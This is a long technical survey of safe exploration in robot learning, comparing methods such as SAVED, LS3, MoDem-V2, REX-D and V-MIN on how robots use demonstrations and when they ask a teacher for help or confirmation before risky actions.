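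The theorem allows many crashes. Its proof relies on data from failed trials and assumes that the system restarts after each one, which is the reset assumption that Plaut and colleagues identify in most such theorems. The limit on failures is also very high. For a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1 per step and α = 1, the formulas in the proof require about 800 billion demonstrations and allow up to about 400 billion failed rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors. Real systems need vastly fewer of both, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how many helicopters a project would need.

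When nobody has tried an action in a given state, the model has no data for predicting its result, so the programmer has to pick a default. The theorem holds whatever the default is, but the robot's behavior depends heavily on it. If the model assumes that untried actions do nothing, the robot will stay close to what the teacher showed. If it assumes that they succeed, the robot may well explore in effect, for example by squeezing the peg harder because the model predicts that this will make it jump into the hole.

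### Using demonstrations as a fence

A successful demonstration also records states from which the demonstrator went on to finish the task. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) uses these states to restrict where the robot explores. Its *safe set* starts with the demonstrated states, and each later success adds the states the robot passed through.

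Before each action, SAVED's planner proposes many short action sequences and simulates each one several times in a learned model. It discards a sequence if any simulated run ends too far from the safe set, or if more than a fraction 1 − β of the runs break a constraint, such as "don't touch the obstacle". The robot then takes the first action of the best remaining sequence and plans again. A plan may leave the safe set partway through as long as its simulated runs end close enough to it, which is how the robot finds faster routes than the teacher's.

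This rule in effect forbids dead ends, because the robot must always be able to return to a state from which the task has worked before. But one success is enough to add a state to the safe set, so in Triangle Tireworld, a teacher who took the short road and was lucky with the tyres would add every town on that road. The tolerance β limits violations only in the model's simulations, so the real violation rate depends on how accurate the model is.

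Thananjeyan and colleagues gave all the algorithms the same demonstrations, so their experiments show how much depends on the way a robot uses demonstrations, not how much it gains from having them. The closest comparison, PETSfD, was a model-based learner with the same constraint check as SAVED, but no safe set or learned estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. On four simulated navigation tasks, SAVED never broke a constraint. PETSfD mostly kept to the constraints too, but it did not complete a single task in its first 100 attempts, so SAVED's advantage here was mainly in completing the tasks. When the researchers removed only the safe set from SAVED, it could still complete the tasks but did so much less often, especially around obstacles.

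The physical test was tying a surgical knot with a da Vinci research robot. One arm had to learn to wrap the thread around the other arm faster than in the demonstrations, without straying more than a centimetre from their path. A hand-written program with some added noise, not a surgeon, produced the 100 demonstrations. SAVED succeeded in over 75% of its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour. PETSfD rarely broke the constraint but almost never tied the knot, and a model-free learner broke the constraint almost every time. After training, SAVED tied the knot in all 20 attempts, taking about 22 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

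These are strong results for an hour's practice, but SAVED occasionally broke the constraint on the real robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues had set β to 0.8, so the planner could accept a sequence even if a fifth of its simulated runs strayed too far. They found some risk useful because the path was so narrow. That setting is reasonable when a violation means drifting a centimetre off course, but it would be a poor choice if a violation meant tearing tissue.

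Someone also has to decide how close a state must be to a past success to count as part of the safe set. When the distance was too small, SAVED could barely explore and its model stayed poor, while too large a distance let it wander into unsafe states. The safe set also ignores the order of events. When the robot had to trace a figure of eight, it found a shortcut at the crossing, where both halves of the path were in the safe set, so Thananjeyan and colleagues had to split the task in two.

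### Stopping at the edge

A robot can be trained to stay within a set of permitted states without a model. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) end the episode as soon as the robot leaves that set, and the robot receives no further reward. A supervisor can end the episode with a red button, or a program can do it using states from recorded demonstrations. The recordings don't need to include the teacher's actions, so video may be enough.

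Let h(s) be the probability that the teacher visits state s at some point in an episode. If the program forbids only states that the teacher never visits, the best policy inside the fence is at least as good as the teacher's. If it also forbids some states that the teacher visits occasionally, the best fenced policy falls short of the teacher by at most

$$H \sum_{s\ \text{forbidden}} h(s)$$

when each reward is between 0 and 1. In a ten-step task, forbidding states whose probabilities add up to 0.05 therefore costs at most 0.5 out of a possible 10. In return, the robot has a smaller world to learn about. On a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice, forbidding half of the states sped up learning dramatically and made little difference to the final result. Ten demonstrations were enough to build a good fence there.

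*Mo' States Mo' Problems* also reports that a simulated cheetah learned to run with the stops, but often learned to flip over and scoot along without them. The experiments measure reward and learning speed, not damage. On a real robot, the stop comes only after the robot has left the permitted states. That is soon enough for an arm drifting towards a shelf, but too late for a peg already rolling. A helicopter cannot simply stop in mid-air.

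### From known states to camera images

SAVED measures distances between states, which works if a state is a short list of numbers but not if it is a camera image. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compresses each image to 32 numbers and trains a classifier to predict whether the robot can complete the task from that state. The classifier learns from failures as well as successes, so a lucky run should count for less than it does in SAVED.

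Wilcox and colleagues also ran LS3 without its safe set, which gives the clearest test of what the safe set contributes. The table shows averages over all training episodes in simulation.

| Task | Success with safe set | Success without | Violations with safe set | Violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point around an obstacle | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reach a target with a two-joint arm | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
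| Push three blocks in turn | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

The safe set raised success on all three tasks. It also cut violations by more than half on the first two, but the difference in the pushing task is within the margin of error.

LS3 compares less well with other methods. On the pushing task, a model-free learner that also started from demonstrations had violations in only 3.3% of episodes, with a success rate of 42.5%. Wilcox and colleagues explain that a robot that makes less progress spends less time near danger. This probably accounts for part of the difference, but LS3 still had about one violation for every six successes, while the model-free learner had about one for every thirteen.

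LS3 also has to learn to recognize violations, so its data must include examples of them. For the peg task, someone would have to lose pegs while recording.

In *MoDem-V2*, Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023) object to SAVED for a related reason. SAVED requires the user to write a function that identifies unsafe states, which is hard to do when the robot sees only part of its surroundings. They instead keep the robot close to the teacher's behaviour. They started from MoDem, a world-model method that learns from a few demonstrations and then explores aggressively. A real arm using MoDem to push a block up a slope pressed so hard that it triggered a safety fault within two episodes of exploration, and Lancaster and colleagues judged MoDem too unsafe to evaluate on the real robot.

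MoDem's demonstrations were fine. The trouble was that its planner considered actions from the robot's whole range straight away, including many that were unlike anything in the data, and the model's predictions for those actions were unreliable. MoDem-V2 makes three changes:

- The planner considers only actions proposed by learned policies, which start out as imitations of the teacher.
- Control passes gradually from the imitation policy to the planner, as the model gathers more data.
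- Several networks estimate the value of each plan, and the planner marks a plan down when they disagree.

In simulation, MoDem-V2 learned about as fast as MoDem and committed far fewer safety violations, defined as exceeding the arm's torque limits or pressing with more than 100 newtons. On the real arm, it learned four tasks from ten demonstrations each, with about two hours of practice or less, and outperformed its initial imitation policy on all of them. Both methods had the same demonstrations in simulation, so the improvement in safety came entirely from how cautiously the robot moved away from them. Penalising high torque did not work as a substitute for this caution, because the robot receives the penalty only after it has pushed too hard.

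### What has become of the idea by 2026

Recent work seems to have separated SAVED's two ingredients, with researchers in control theory keeping the safe set. *SIT-LMPC* (2026) builds one from earlier successful runs and can start it with safe human demonstrations or with a controller that is safe but performs badly. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires every exploratory plan to end in a safe set under *all* the models still plausible. That test is stricter than SAVED's handful of simulations and better addresses the concern that the model may be wrong.

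Robot learning still uses demonstrations, but mostly to save time. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026), a large comparison of ways to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning, names unsafe random exploration as one of two main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on robots, but the combinations it proposes are meant to reduce the amount of practice. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) presents a method that learns a reward and a world model from demonstrations without recorded actions. All 96 of its training runs started from scratch on real robots, and the method is designed to need less human intervention.

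*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the clearest example of using demonstrations to help a robot with its task and a separate method to keep it safe. The robot replays successful pieces of a single demonstration when it gets stuck, while hand-written geometric rules keep it from hitting things. *SafeDojo* learns its safety signal from imagined runs in a world model. Using a separate source for safety makes sense because a successful demonstration shows one way to avoid an accident but reveals little about how close the accident was.

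### A teacher who waits to see what the robot needs

All these methods rely on demonstrations that the teacher gave before seeing the robot make mistakes. In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010), the robot tries first. If it does worse than the teacher would have, the teacher demonstrates the task from the same starting point.

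Walsh and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a combination lock. With 20 two-way switches, there are about a million settings, and trying a wrong one gives the robot almost no information about the right one. A robot alone may have to try nearly all of them, but it can learn the right setting from a single demonstration. They prove that, for a broad class of problems including this one, the number of useful demonstrations the robot needs grows only polynomially. They also tested the method on a small Lego robot, which a person taught by driving it around. It learned a taxi task from 5 demonstrations and 159 steps of experience. When it also had to learn what happens near walls, it needed 10 demonstrations and 516 steps.

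The robot gets help only after a bad attempt, however, and the teacher may waste time on things that it could have learned alone. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore have the robot report, before each episode, how much reward it expects to earn. The teacher gives a demonstration if

$$U_A < V_T - \frac{k-1}{k}\,\varepsilon$$

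where U_A is the robot's forecast, V_T is what the teacher would earn, ε is the shortfall that the teacher will tolerate, and k, which is at least 2, sets how accurate the robot's model has to be.

In the peg task, the teacher stands each peg up first and earns about 0.90. With ε = 0.10 and k = 2, the teacher gives a demonstration whenever the robot's forecast is below 0.85. Suppose the robot has learned only to place pegs that are lying down, and correctly predicts that this works 70% of the time. Its forecast is then 0.70, so it gets a demonstration before it loses another peg.

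In a simulated blocks world, the robot had to learn when each action was possible and how often it worked. The first problem was like the combination lock, but the robot could solve the second by practice. In 28 of 30 trials, it needed only one demonstration and learned everything else alone. A more pessimistic learner kept receiving demonstrations for several episodes. An optimistic learner always forecast a high reward, so it never received a demonstration and spent its time on a search that had little chance of succeeding.

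That last result shows why the scheme is weak as a safety measure. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that placing a lying peg always works. It reports 1.0, the teacher gives no demonstration, and the robot loses three pegs in ten until its estimate falls below 0.85. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison intend an over-confident student to learn from its own mistakes, because they judge demonstrations to be a far greater burden than practice. For a robot that can break things, practice may well be the greater burden.

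The teacher still makes the decision, and needs to know V_T to make it. The 2010 paper includes a version in which the robot comes closer to making a request. The robot assumes that an action is impossible unless it has seen that action work in similar conditions, so sometimes it can't find a plan. It then asks for a demonstration by ending the episode or, if it can't do that, by acting at random until the time runs out. Having no plan is a sensible reason to ask for help, but acting at random is a bad way for a robot arm to do it.

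## How does a planning robot work out when to ask for a demonstration?

An obvious time for a planning robot to ask for help is when its planner cannot find any way to reach the goal. Martínez and colleagues used this test in REX-D ("Relational Exploration with Demonstrations"), which adds requests for demonstrations to REX, the exploration algorithm that pools its counts of similar situations. The test works well when the robot lacks an action, but helps little when it has a bad plan and no sign that a better one exists. A later algorithm, V-MIN, is meant to solve that problem.

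### The loop, line by line

The robot begins with a goal, but no actions and no model. It then repeats these steps:

1. It updates its model with everything it has recorded so far.
2. It observes the current state and checks its counts. If it has tried any of its actions fewer than ζ times in situations like this one, it takes the action with the lowest count.
3. If every count has reached ζ, it plans. If the planner finds a way to the goal, the robot takes the first action of the plan.
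4. If the planner finds nothing, the robot requests a demonstration, and the teacher performs the best action for the current state.
5. It records the result, whoever performed the action.

Only step 4 is new. At that point REX would plan a route to unfamiliar states and explore them. In the first round the robot has no actions, so no count can be too low and no plan is possible. It therefore calls the teacher straight away. If the teacher shows an action that the robot lacks, the robot adds it to its list. The teacher normally shows only one action per request, because the robot tries to plan again as soon as it has seen that action.

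The order of the steps matters for safety because the robot must test each action ζ times in each kind of situation before it can ask for a demonstration there. Step 3 also accepts any plan that can reach the goal, so REX-D may settle for a poor solution, as Martínez Martínez points out in *Learning relational models with human interaction for planning in robotics*. In the peg example, a robot that can only place lying pegs already has a plan, so it will never ask to be shown a better way.

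### Action rules

REX-D models its actions with the same kind of rules as REX. A rule for placing pegs might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Place peg P in hole H |
| Conditions | P is upright, H is empty, the separator is not in place |
| Outcome with probability 0.95 | P is in H, and H is no longer empty |
| Outcome with probability 0.05 | Something else happens |

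P and H stand for any peg and any hole, and the last line is REX's catch-all category.

One action can have several rules. In the Cranfield assembly, the gripper can normally hold the separator at its centre. If the pendulum is already in place, the fingers would hit it, so the gripper has to hold the separator at one side. Martínez and colleagues show the two rules the robot learned for "place separator", which have different conditions and probabilities of success. The conditions of two such rules must not overlap, or the planner would have two conflicting predictions for the same action.

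Once the robot has the right conditions, it can estimate the probabilities by counting outcomes. Finding the conditions is much harder, and a demonstration helps most with that step.

### Why one success is worth so much

Suppose a robot has to learn the action open(X, Y), which opens a box only if X and Y are connected in a particular way. Martínez and colleagues use this example to work out how many trials the robot might need. The robot can observe two kinds of fact: whether one object is connected to another, and whether an object is switched on. The number of facts that might matter is

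$$|P| = \sum_{p} v^{\,k_p}$$

where v is the number of objects in the rule and k_p is the number of objects that a fact of kind p mentions. "Connected" mentions two objects, which gives 2² = 4 possible facts (X to Y, Y to X, and each object to itself). "On" mentions one, which gives 2 more. Each of the six facts may have to be true or may have to be false, so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In the worst case only one of them works, and the robot finds it last, after trying the action in 64 different states.

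As with the combination lock, a failed attempt rules out only one combination. A success is far more informative because the action's conditions must have held in the state where it worked. The robot can then change one fact at a time and see whether the action still works, which takes about one trial per fact, or six in this example.

The difference grows quickly with the number of facts that might matter. Martínez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to picking up a block in Exploding Blocksworld, a planning-competition problem, where there are 16 such facts. In the worst case, the robot needs 65,536 trials if it has no successful example and 16 if it has one. A second success can rule out more facts, because only those shared by both states can be conditions.

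Demonstrations save less in practice than these figures suggest. The real pick-up rule has four conditions, and most facts are irrelevant to most actions, so a robot will usually succeed by chance long before the worst case. The calculation also treats a single failure as proof that the changed fact was necessary. If an action works only 60% of the time, a failure may just be bad luck, and it would take five failures in a row for the chance of bad luck alone causing them to fall to 1%.

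This argument is based on the number of trials and doesn't account for the damage they could cause. After the demonstration, the robot still learns the conditions for an action by trying it where it may not work. Sixteen such tests are much better than thousands, but in one of them the robot may try to place a peg that is lying down.

### Excuses: telling the teacher what is missing

A failed plan shows that the robot is missing something, but not what. A teacher who has to guess may demonstrate an action the robot can already do. Martínez and colleagues give an example from the Cranfield assembly in which a round peg, the pendulum and the front faceplate are still on the table. The robot can place pegs but has never seen anyone place a pendulum. Placing the peg and placing the pendulum are equally good next steps, so a teacher without guidance might well demonstrate placing the peg and waste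 the request.

The robot computes an *excuse*, the smallest change to the current state that would let its planner find a plan. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) introduced the idea in *Coming Up With Good Excuses* as a way to explain why a planner has failed. Here the excuse is "the pendulum is in place", because the robot could then place the peg and carry on.

To find excuses, the robot uses its rules to work out which facts depend on which others, leaving out unlikely effects. It works backwards from the goal to collect every fact that could contribute to it, and mainly keeps those that none of its actions can bring about from the current state. It then changes each of these facts in turn, in the planner only, and checks which changes lead to the best plans.

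A planner could always find an excuse by changing the goal, for example by assuming that the faceplate is already on. The definition of a good excuse therefore excludes changes that another excuse can explain. Once the pendulum is in, the robot can put the faceplate on by itself (assuming it has that action), so the missing pendulum is the better excuse.

The robot turns the excuse into one of two kinds of message:

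- A condition may be wrong. The robot reports that it wants to pick up a block, but that its rule requires the block to be on the table. If this isn't really necessary, the teacher picks up the block from where it is, and the robot corrects the rule.
- An effect is missing. The robot reports that it doesn't know how to get rid of a flat tyre, and the teacher shows it how to change one.

The second message can also reveal a dead end, though only after the damage is done. If the robot reports that it doesn't know how to repair a broken table, there may be no action to demonstrate, in which case the teacher tells the robot that the episode has failed. The planner can't distinguish a missing action from an irreversible accident on its own, because both leave it without a plan.

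Excuses are not always right. Martínez and colleagues assume that an excuse points to a wrong condition or a missing effect, but acknowledge that in some problems it may point to a route that doesn't exist. The messages also depend on the facts having sensible names. A teacher with no technical training can act on "pendulumPlaced", but probably not on "p17".

### Trying another explanation before asking

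The robot also uses excuses to avoid some requests. With a threshold as low as ζ = 2, it starts to rely on its rules after very little evidence. Several sets of rules may explain that evidence equally well, and the learner may have picked the wrong one.

Suppose every block the robot has picked up so far was on the table and had nothing on top of it. The learner has to guess which fact matters, and it guesses "on the table". Now the robot needs a block that is standing on another block. It finds no plan, and the excuse is "the block is on the table". Before calling the teacher, the robot tries replacing that condition in the rule with each fact that is true in the current state, one at a time. It keeps a new rule only if that rule explains all the past trials about as well as the old one and also produces a plan. The condition "nothing is on top of the block" passes both tests, so the robot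 adopts the new rule and picks up the block.

Letting the robot act on a guess saves the teacher's time. In Exploding Blocksworld, rule alternatives and subgoals (described below) reduced the number of requests, but Martínez and colleagues report that the new plans sometimes led the robot into a dead end, while demonstrations followed the best path. Counting only requests would show a clear improvement, but in a task where mistakes are permanent, the risk of a dead end may outweigh the time saved.

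The search also needs much more computation if an excuse changes several facts, because the number of possible replacements grows exponentially. The experiments used only excuses that changed one fact.

### Finishing the known steps first

In its basic form, REX-D has the robot ask for help whenever it cannot plan the whole task, so the robot may ask too early. Suppose it can place every part except the front faceplate, which goes on last. It has no complete plan, so it asks for help before it has placed anything. The teacher cannot demonstrate the faceplate yet and has to put in a peg instead. The robot still has no complete plan, so it asks again, and the teacher ends up assembling nearly everything.

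The robot uses subgoals to prevent this. It removes from its goal everything that depends on the excuse and adds the requirements it can meet without help. Here it replaces "faceplate in place" with "pegs, separator and pendulum in place". It asks for a demonstration only after completing those steps.

Martínez and colleagues tested this by replacing the faceplate with a new type after four assemblies. The new faceplate needed the pegs and separator but not a pendulum. The robot asked for one demonstration when it used subgoals, but without them the teacher had to perform every step.

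### What the teacher added to REX

Martínez and colleagues compared REX and REX-D on three problems, with a known-state threshold of 2 and a limit of 100 actions per episode. They report that demonstrations and rule analysis reduced exploration by up to 60% in some problems and improved the success rate by 35% in others.

In Exploding Blocksworld, the robot has to arrange blocks in a given layout. A block may explode when the robot puts it down, which destroys whatever is underneath. The robot can't pick up a destroyed block or build on it, and an explosion can also destroy the table. A good plan therefore puts blocks down on things the robot won't need later. REX took about 120 more exploratory actions than REX-D to learn the task. REX-D made five to seven requests for demonstrations, depending on the version, and none after the fifth episode.

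The result in Triangle Tireworld, where the short road has no spare tyres, was less reassuring. REX-D did better than REX because the first demonstrations took the car along the road with spares, where it could learn to change a tyre. It also used more actions per episode, because the safe road is longer. But if the car had no flat tyre near a spare in the early episodes, REX-D made the same mistake as REX and kept to the short road. It didn't ask for a better route after the car was stranded, because the planner could still find a way to the goal on the short road.

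The third problem was the Cranfield assembly, in one version where every action worked and another where each action worked 60% of the time. REX had to explore heavily, especially in the second version. With rule alternatives, REX-D needed only its initial demonstrations in the first version and a few extra ones in the second. This is good evidence that asking for demonstrations saves time on an industrial task, but it isn't evidence about safety, because the simulated assembly had no dead ends and a teacher was always available, so every run eventually succeeded.

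A further test of REX-D on the same assembly changed the starting setup twice. After four normal episodes, one peg started on its side, and after four more episodes, the separator was already in place with no pegs behind it. The robot needed a new action each time, first to stand the peg up and then to take the separator out. It tried a few actions, found that it had no plan, and asked for a demonstration. It needed far less help than a robot that started from scratch after each change.

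Unlike in the running example, placing a lying peg always fails in this test, so the robot soon runs out of plans and asks for a demonstration of something else. REX-D readily asks for help when an action never works, but not when it sometimes works and sometimes causes damage.

### How far to trust the comparison

The teacher in these experiments was a computer program that planned with the correct rules. Martínez and colleagues chose this because hundreds of runs would have been tedious for a person, and they argue that a human teacher would have produced the same results. That seems optimistic, because the program always showed the best action and always used the robot's messages, whereas a person might misread a message or choose a second-best action. REX-D can learn from worse demonstrations as long as they lead to the goal, but it may then learn a worse policy or make more requests.

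For the two competition problems, REX's results came from the earlier paper by Lang and colleagues, not from new runs. Martínez and colleagues say the results aren't directly comparable, because only REX-D had demonstrations. They also explain that in the Cranfield comparison, REX received the list of actions in advance (though not their conditions or effects), while REX-D started without one. This makes REX-D's advantage there more impressive, but it also means the experiments don't isolate the effect of asking at the right moment. A robot that received the same five demonstrations at the start would have been a useful comparison.

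The group installed REX-D on a real arm, but all the figures come from simulation. On the arm, the system had to recognize every object perfectly and track it without interruption, and the robot's skills were limited to simple picking and placing.

### V-MIN: asking when the best plan is not good enough

REX-D asks whether there is a plan. Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2015), in *V-MIN*, replaced this with a question about how good the plan is. The user chooses a value Vmin, the least reward that the robot should expect to collect. The robot makes a request when

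$$\max_{\pi} \hat{V}^{\pi}(s) < V_{\min}$$

where the left-hand side is the value of the best plan that the robot can find from state s.

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's teacher made the same kind of comparison, using the forecast the robot reported to decide whether to step in. In V-MIN the robot makes the comparison itself, so the teacher doesn't have to check a forecast before every episode.

V-MIN adds "request a demonstration" to the planner's list of actions, with a reward of Vmin, and the planner chooses it whenever nothing else is worth as much. Without further rules, the planner could collect some reward first, then make a request and add Vmin to the total. V-MIN prevents this with two marker facts. Every ordinary action marks the plan as started, and a request is possible only in a plan that hasn't started. A request marks the plan as finished, after which no other action is possible,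 so a plan that includes a request can't include anything else.

The rest of V-MIN follows the R-MAX version of REX, so its planner gives the maximum reward to anything the robot hasn't tested enough. The pseudocode mistakenly gives this reward to known rules, so a robot that followed it literally would favour what it has already tested. The paper's text gives the reward to unknown rules, as does the second description of the algorithm in *Relational Reinforcement Learning for Planning with Exogenous Effects* (Martínez, Alenyà and colleagues, 2017).

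Because of this optimism, V-MIN, like REX-D, explores before it asks. While the robot can still reach a promising untested action, its predicted value stays above Vmin, so it does not request a demonstration. As in Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's scheme, a robot that overestimates how well it will do also gets no help until failures lower its estimate.

### Does V-MIN find the safe road?

Martínez and colleagues tested V-MIN in Triangle Tireworld with a 35% chance of a flat tyre per move and a known-state threshold of 3. Over 250 runs, V-MIN always learned the safe road, while REX and REX-D sometimes didn't. V-MIN needed an average of 3.87 demonstrations and about 14 exploratory actions. REX-D needed an average of 2.65 demonstrations.

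REX-D's average of 2.65 demonstrations helps to explain why it fell short. The car has three actions (move, load a spare, and change a tyre), and the robot can learn each one only from a demonstration. An average below three means that in some runs REX-D never saw at least one of them. It could already reach the goal without the missing action, so it didn't ask. With V-MIN, each stranded car lowers the value of the short road until that value falls below Vmin, and the robot then asks for a demonstration of something better. This took only about one extra demonstration.

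In a later Tireworld test, V-MIN made the robot's final policy safer, but the robot had to discover the danger through accidents first. Martínez and colleagues report that it initially chose the shortest road and got stranded half the time. The planner switched to the longer road only after the robot had learned about flat tyres and spares.

The result also depends on choosing Vmin well. Martínez and colleagues set it slightly below the best achievable value, so someone has to know or guess that value. In the earlier example with a four-move short road, the car gets through 27% of the time. If arriving is worth 1 and there is no discount, the short road has a value of 0.27. With a Vmin of 0.2, the robot would accept that road and behave like REX-D.

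REX-D already did well in Exploding Blocksworld, so V-MIN had less room to improve on it. V-MIN made more demonstration requests on average (7.08, against 5.67 for REX-D), but it explored less and had a slightly higher success rate. REX needed about 250 extra exploratory actions in this test, about twice as many as in the earlier comparison. The two figures are for different versions of REX with different thresholds, so they shouldn't be combined.

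Martínez and colleagues also offer a theoretical comparison for Tireworld, which is best ignored. They give an upper bound of 2.2 million for R-MAX and an estimate of about 4,000 for V-MIN. But their formula for R-MAX, with S states, A actions, an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of α = 0.9, gives

$$\frac{|S||A|\,\zeta}{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)^2} = \frac{50 \times 43 \times 3}{0.1 \times 0.01} = 6.45 \text{ million}$$

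The calculation seems to leave out the factor of 3, which would give 2.15 million. It also uses 50, the number of possible facts, as the number of states, although 50 true-or-false facts allow up to 2⁵⁰ states. None of this affects the experiments, and the 14 exploratory actions are a much better guide to what V-MIN needs.

### What a higher standard costs

A simulated table-clearing task shows how the number of requests depends on Vmin. The table holds three plates and a cup, with a fork on one of the plates. The robot earns 5 for clearing everything, and loses 1 for each stack it carries to the kitchen, 0.05 for every other action, and 5 for each broken object. If it carries the four stacks as they are, it earns about 1. To earn more, it has to combine them, but a badly built stack may fall.

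The next table shows the average number of requests over 100 runs. The middle column follows from the rewards.

| Vmin | Most stacks that meet the standard | Demonstrations requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | 1.39 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 5.34 |
| 3.2 | 1 | 8.09 |
| Raised from 1.2 to 3.2 in two steps | 3, then 2, then 1 | 8.18 |

REX-D carried the stacks to the kitchen without improving them, because that already counted as reaching the goal. V-MIN kept learning until it met the standard. Raising Vmin in steps took almost no extra work, so a teacher who doesn't know the right value can start low and raise it until the robot behaves acceptably. On a task with dead ends, though, starting low means accepting a worse policy for a while. The robot can also use what it has learned on new tasks. Over three versions of the table task, a robot with Vmin at 3.2 made 8.68 requests if it kept its model and 16.6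 if it started afresh each time.

Vmin is a minimum standard for the total reward, not a safety limit, so a plan can make up for breakages with speed. If each breakage lowers the reward by 5, a plan that would earn 3.8 with no breakages still meets a standard of 3.2 when it breaks an object in 12% of attempts, because 3.8 − 0.12 × 5 = 3.2. The user could increase the penalty for breakages, but would then have to work out a new Vmin. V-MIN doesn't learn a reward function, so the user must also supply one in advance.

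### A fairer test against REX

Martínez and colleagues later ran REX and V-MIN with the same rule learner on the Crossing Traffic problem, a cleaner comparison than the one with REX's published results. A robot has to cross a grid while cars arrive at random from one side. If a car hits it, the robot disappears and the episode is lost. The best strategy is to step back, watch for cars, and cross when the way is clear.

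When a car arrived in each lane 30% of the time, V-MIN needed an average of 3.25 demonstrations, and REX took longer to reach a high reward. When cars arrived 60% of the time, V-MIN needed 5.20 demonstrations, and REX failed to learn a good model. REX had treated important actions as known even though it had tried them only after a collision or at the edge of the grid, where they could not work. The collisions kept the robot from learning how to avoid them, and a few demonstrations solved this problem.

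On a larger grid, V-MIN needed 7.04 demonstrations. About one of these came after the tenth episode, mostly because the robot met new situations, such as having to retreat from a group of cars. Requests become rare with experience, but a teacher who leaves after the first few episodes will miss some.

### Thirty steps at a real table

The same paper used V-MIN on a real arm that had to clear a table while people kept bringing more dishes. The robot built piles, and a person standing in for a mobile robot took them away. The arm learned over five sessions of 30 steps each and kept its model between sessions. It lost 1 point per step for each object left on the table, so rewards closer to zero are better.

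| Session | Objects | Requests | Robot's reward | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates and cups | 10 | 7 | −48 | −41 |
| With cutlery | 13 | 6 | −90 | −64 |
| With cutlery, repeated | 13 | 3 | −82 | −65 |
| More objects | 18 | 4 | −148 | −97 |
| More objects, repeated | 18 | 1 | −130 | −101 |

The robot made 21 requests in 150 steps, and fewer each time it repeated a session of the same difficulty. It learned quickly for a physical robot that started with no actions, but Martínez and colleagues first had to make its movements more reliable, because frequent failures would have required many more trials.

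A published log of the first two sessions shows what requests look like outside a simulator. Two of the 13 requests came when the best action was to wait, because someone was about to take the pile, and the teacher answered by doing nothing. Another was a false alarm. The robot had a good plan, but when it revised its estimate of how often new dishes would arrive, the plan's value fell below Vmin, which was set too high. The teacher had to correct Vmin. On another occasion, the teacher showed the best action for the table, although a different one would have taught the robot more.

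In the most worrying entry, the robot put a plate on a pile containing a cup and a knife. The pile became unstable, and nobody could take it away. The robot asked for a demonstration, and the teacher took the plate off. On the next step, the robot put the plate back as an exploratory action, which made the pile unstable again. It then removed the plate by itself without causing any harm. With a taller pile of china, putting the plate back might have broken something.

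## How can a robot recognise a dangerous action and ask before taking it?

REX-D and V-MIN request help from the teacher when the robot has no plan or only a poor one. Neither can distinguish a harmless experiment from a dangerous one, so the table-clearing arm put a plate back on a pile that had just become unstable.

*Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning* (Martínez et al., 2014) added a danger check to REX-D. The robot works out which of its actions can cause a dead end and asks the teacher to confirm any such action before taking it.

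### Finding the cause of a dead end

When the robot has no plan and the teacher confirms that it has reached a dead end, the robot looks for the cause:

1. It computes an excuse, as it does for other failed plans.
2. It lists the facts that differ between the real state and the excuse.
3. It marks as dangerous every rule that has one of those facts among its outcomes.

If a peg has rolled away, the excuse might be "the peg is within reach". The robot then marks the rule for placing lying pegs, because one of that rule's outcomes puts the peg out of reach. If a car has a flat tyre and the robot has never learned to change one, the excuse is "the tyre is not flat". The robot then marks the rule for moving.

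One accident can produce several warnings, because the robot marks any rule that can lead to the same fact, even if that outcome has so far done no harm.

The robot also treats marked rules as known, so it no longer tries them just to learn more about them. However, this would not have stopped it from putting the plate back. The robot analyses only dead ends, not near misses, and it had not reached a dead end because the teacher was able to take the plate off the pile.

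The check can also miss rare accidents. The rule learner may put them in its "something else happens" category, which contains no facts, so the robot has nothing to match against the excuse.

### Adding up the risk

A marked rule is not dangerous everywhere. A flat tyre is harmless if the car has a spare and the robot can fit it. Before taking an action covered by a marked rule, the robot therefore simulates each possible outcome and runs its planner from the resulting state. It then adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that leave it without a plan:

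$$p_{\text{dead}} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{no plan after outcome } i} p_i$$

If this sum is greater than the accepted risk σ, the robot asks the teacher to confirm the action. Each rule has its own σ, which starts at 0, so at first the robot asks whenever there is any chance of a dead end.

Consider Triangle Tireworld with a 35% chance of a flat tyre per move. The robot has been stranded once, can't change a tyre, and plans to take the short road. If the tyre holds, which has a probability of 0.65, the planner can still find a way to the goal. If the tyre goes flat, it can't. The sum is 0.35, so the robot asks, and the teacher demonstrates a move towards the road with spares. (For a move into the goal town itself, the sum would be 0, because a flat tyre on arrival does no harm.)

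The robot has to ask on the long road as well. It doesn't yet know how to use a spare, so a flat tyre looks just as fatal there. This time the teacher approves the move, and the robot raises the accepted risk:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \max(\sigma,\ p_{\text{dead}} + \varepsilon)$$

With ε = 0.01, σ becomes 0.36. If the car then gets a flat tyre next to a spare, the robot has no plan, so it requests a demonstration and the teacher changes the tyre. After that, the planner can find a way to recover from a flat tyre wherever there is a spare, so the risk of driving to such a town falls to 0.

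### What an approval covers

Some tasks always carry a little risk, so a robot that accepted no risk would never stop asking about them. Suppose that an upright peg rolls away in 5% of attempts. The robot asks the first time, the teacher approves, and σ, the risk accepted for that rule, rises to 0.06. The robot can now place upright pegs without asking. Pegs lying on their sides come under a different rule, whose σ is still 0, so the robot still asks about those.

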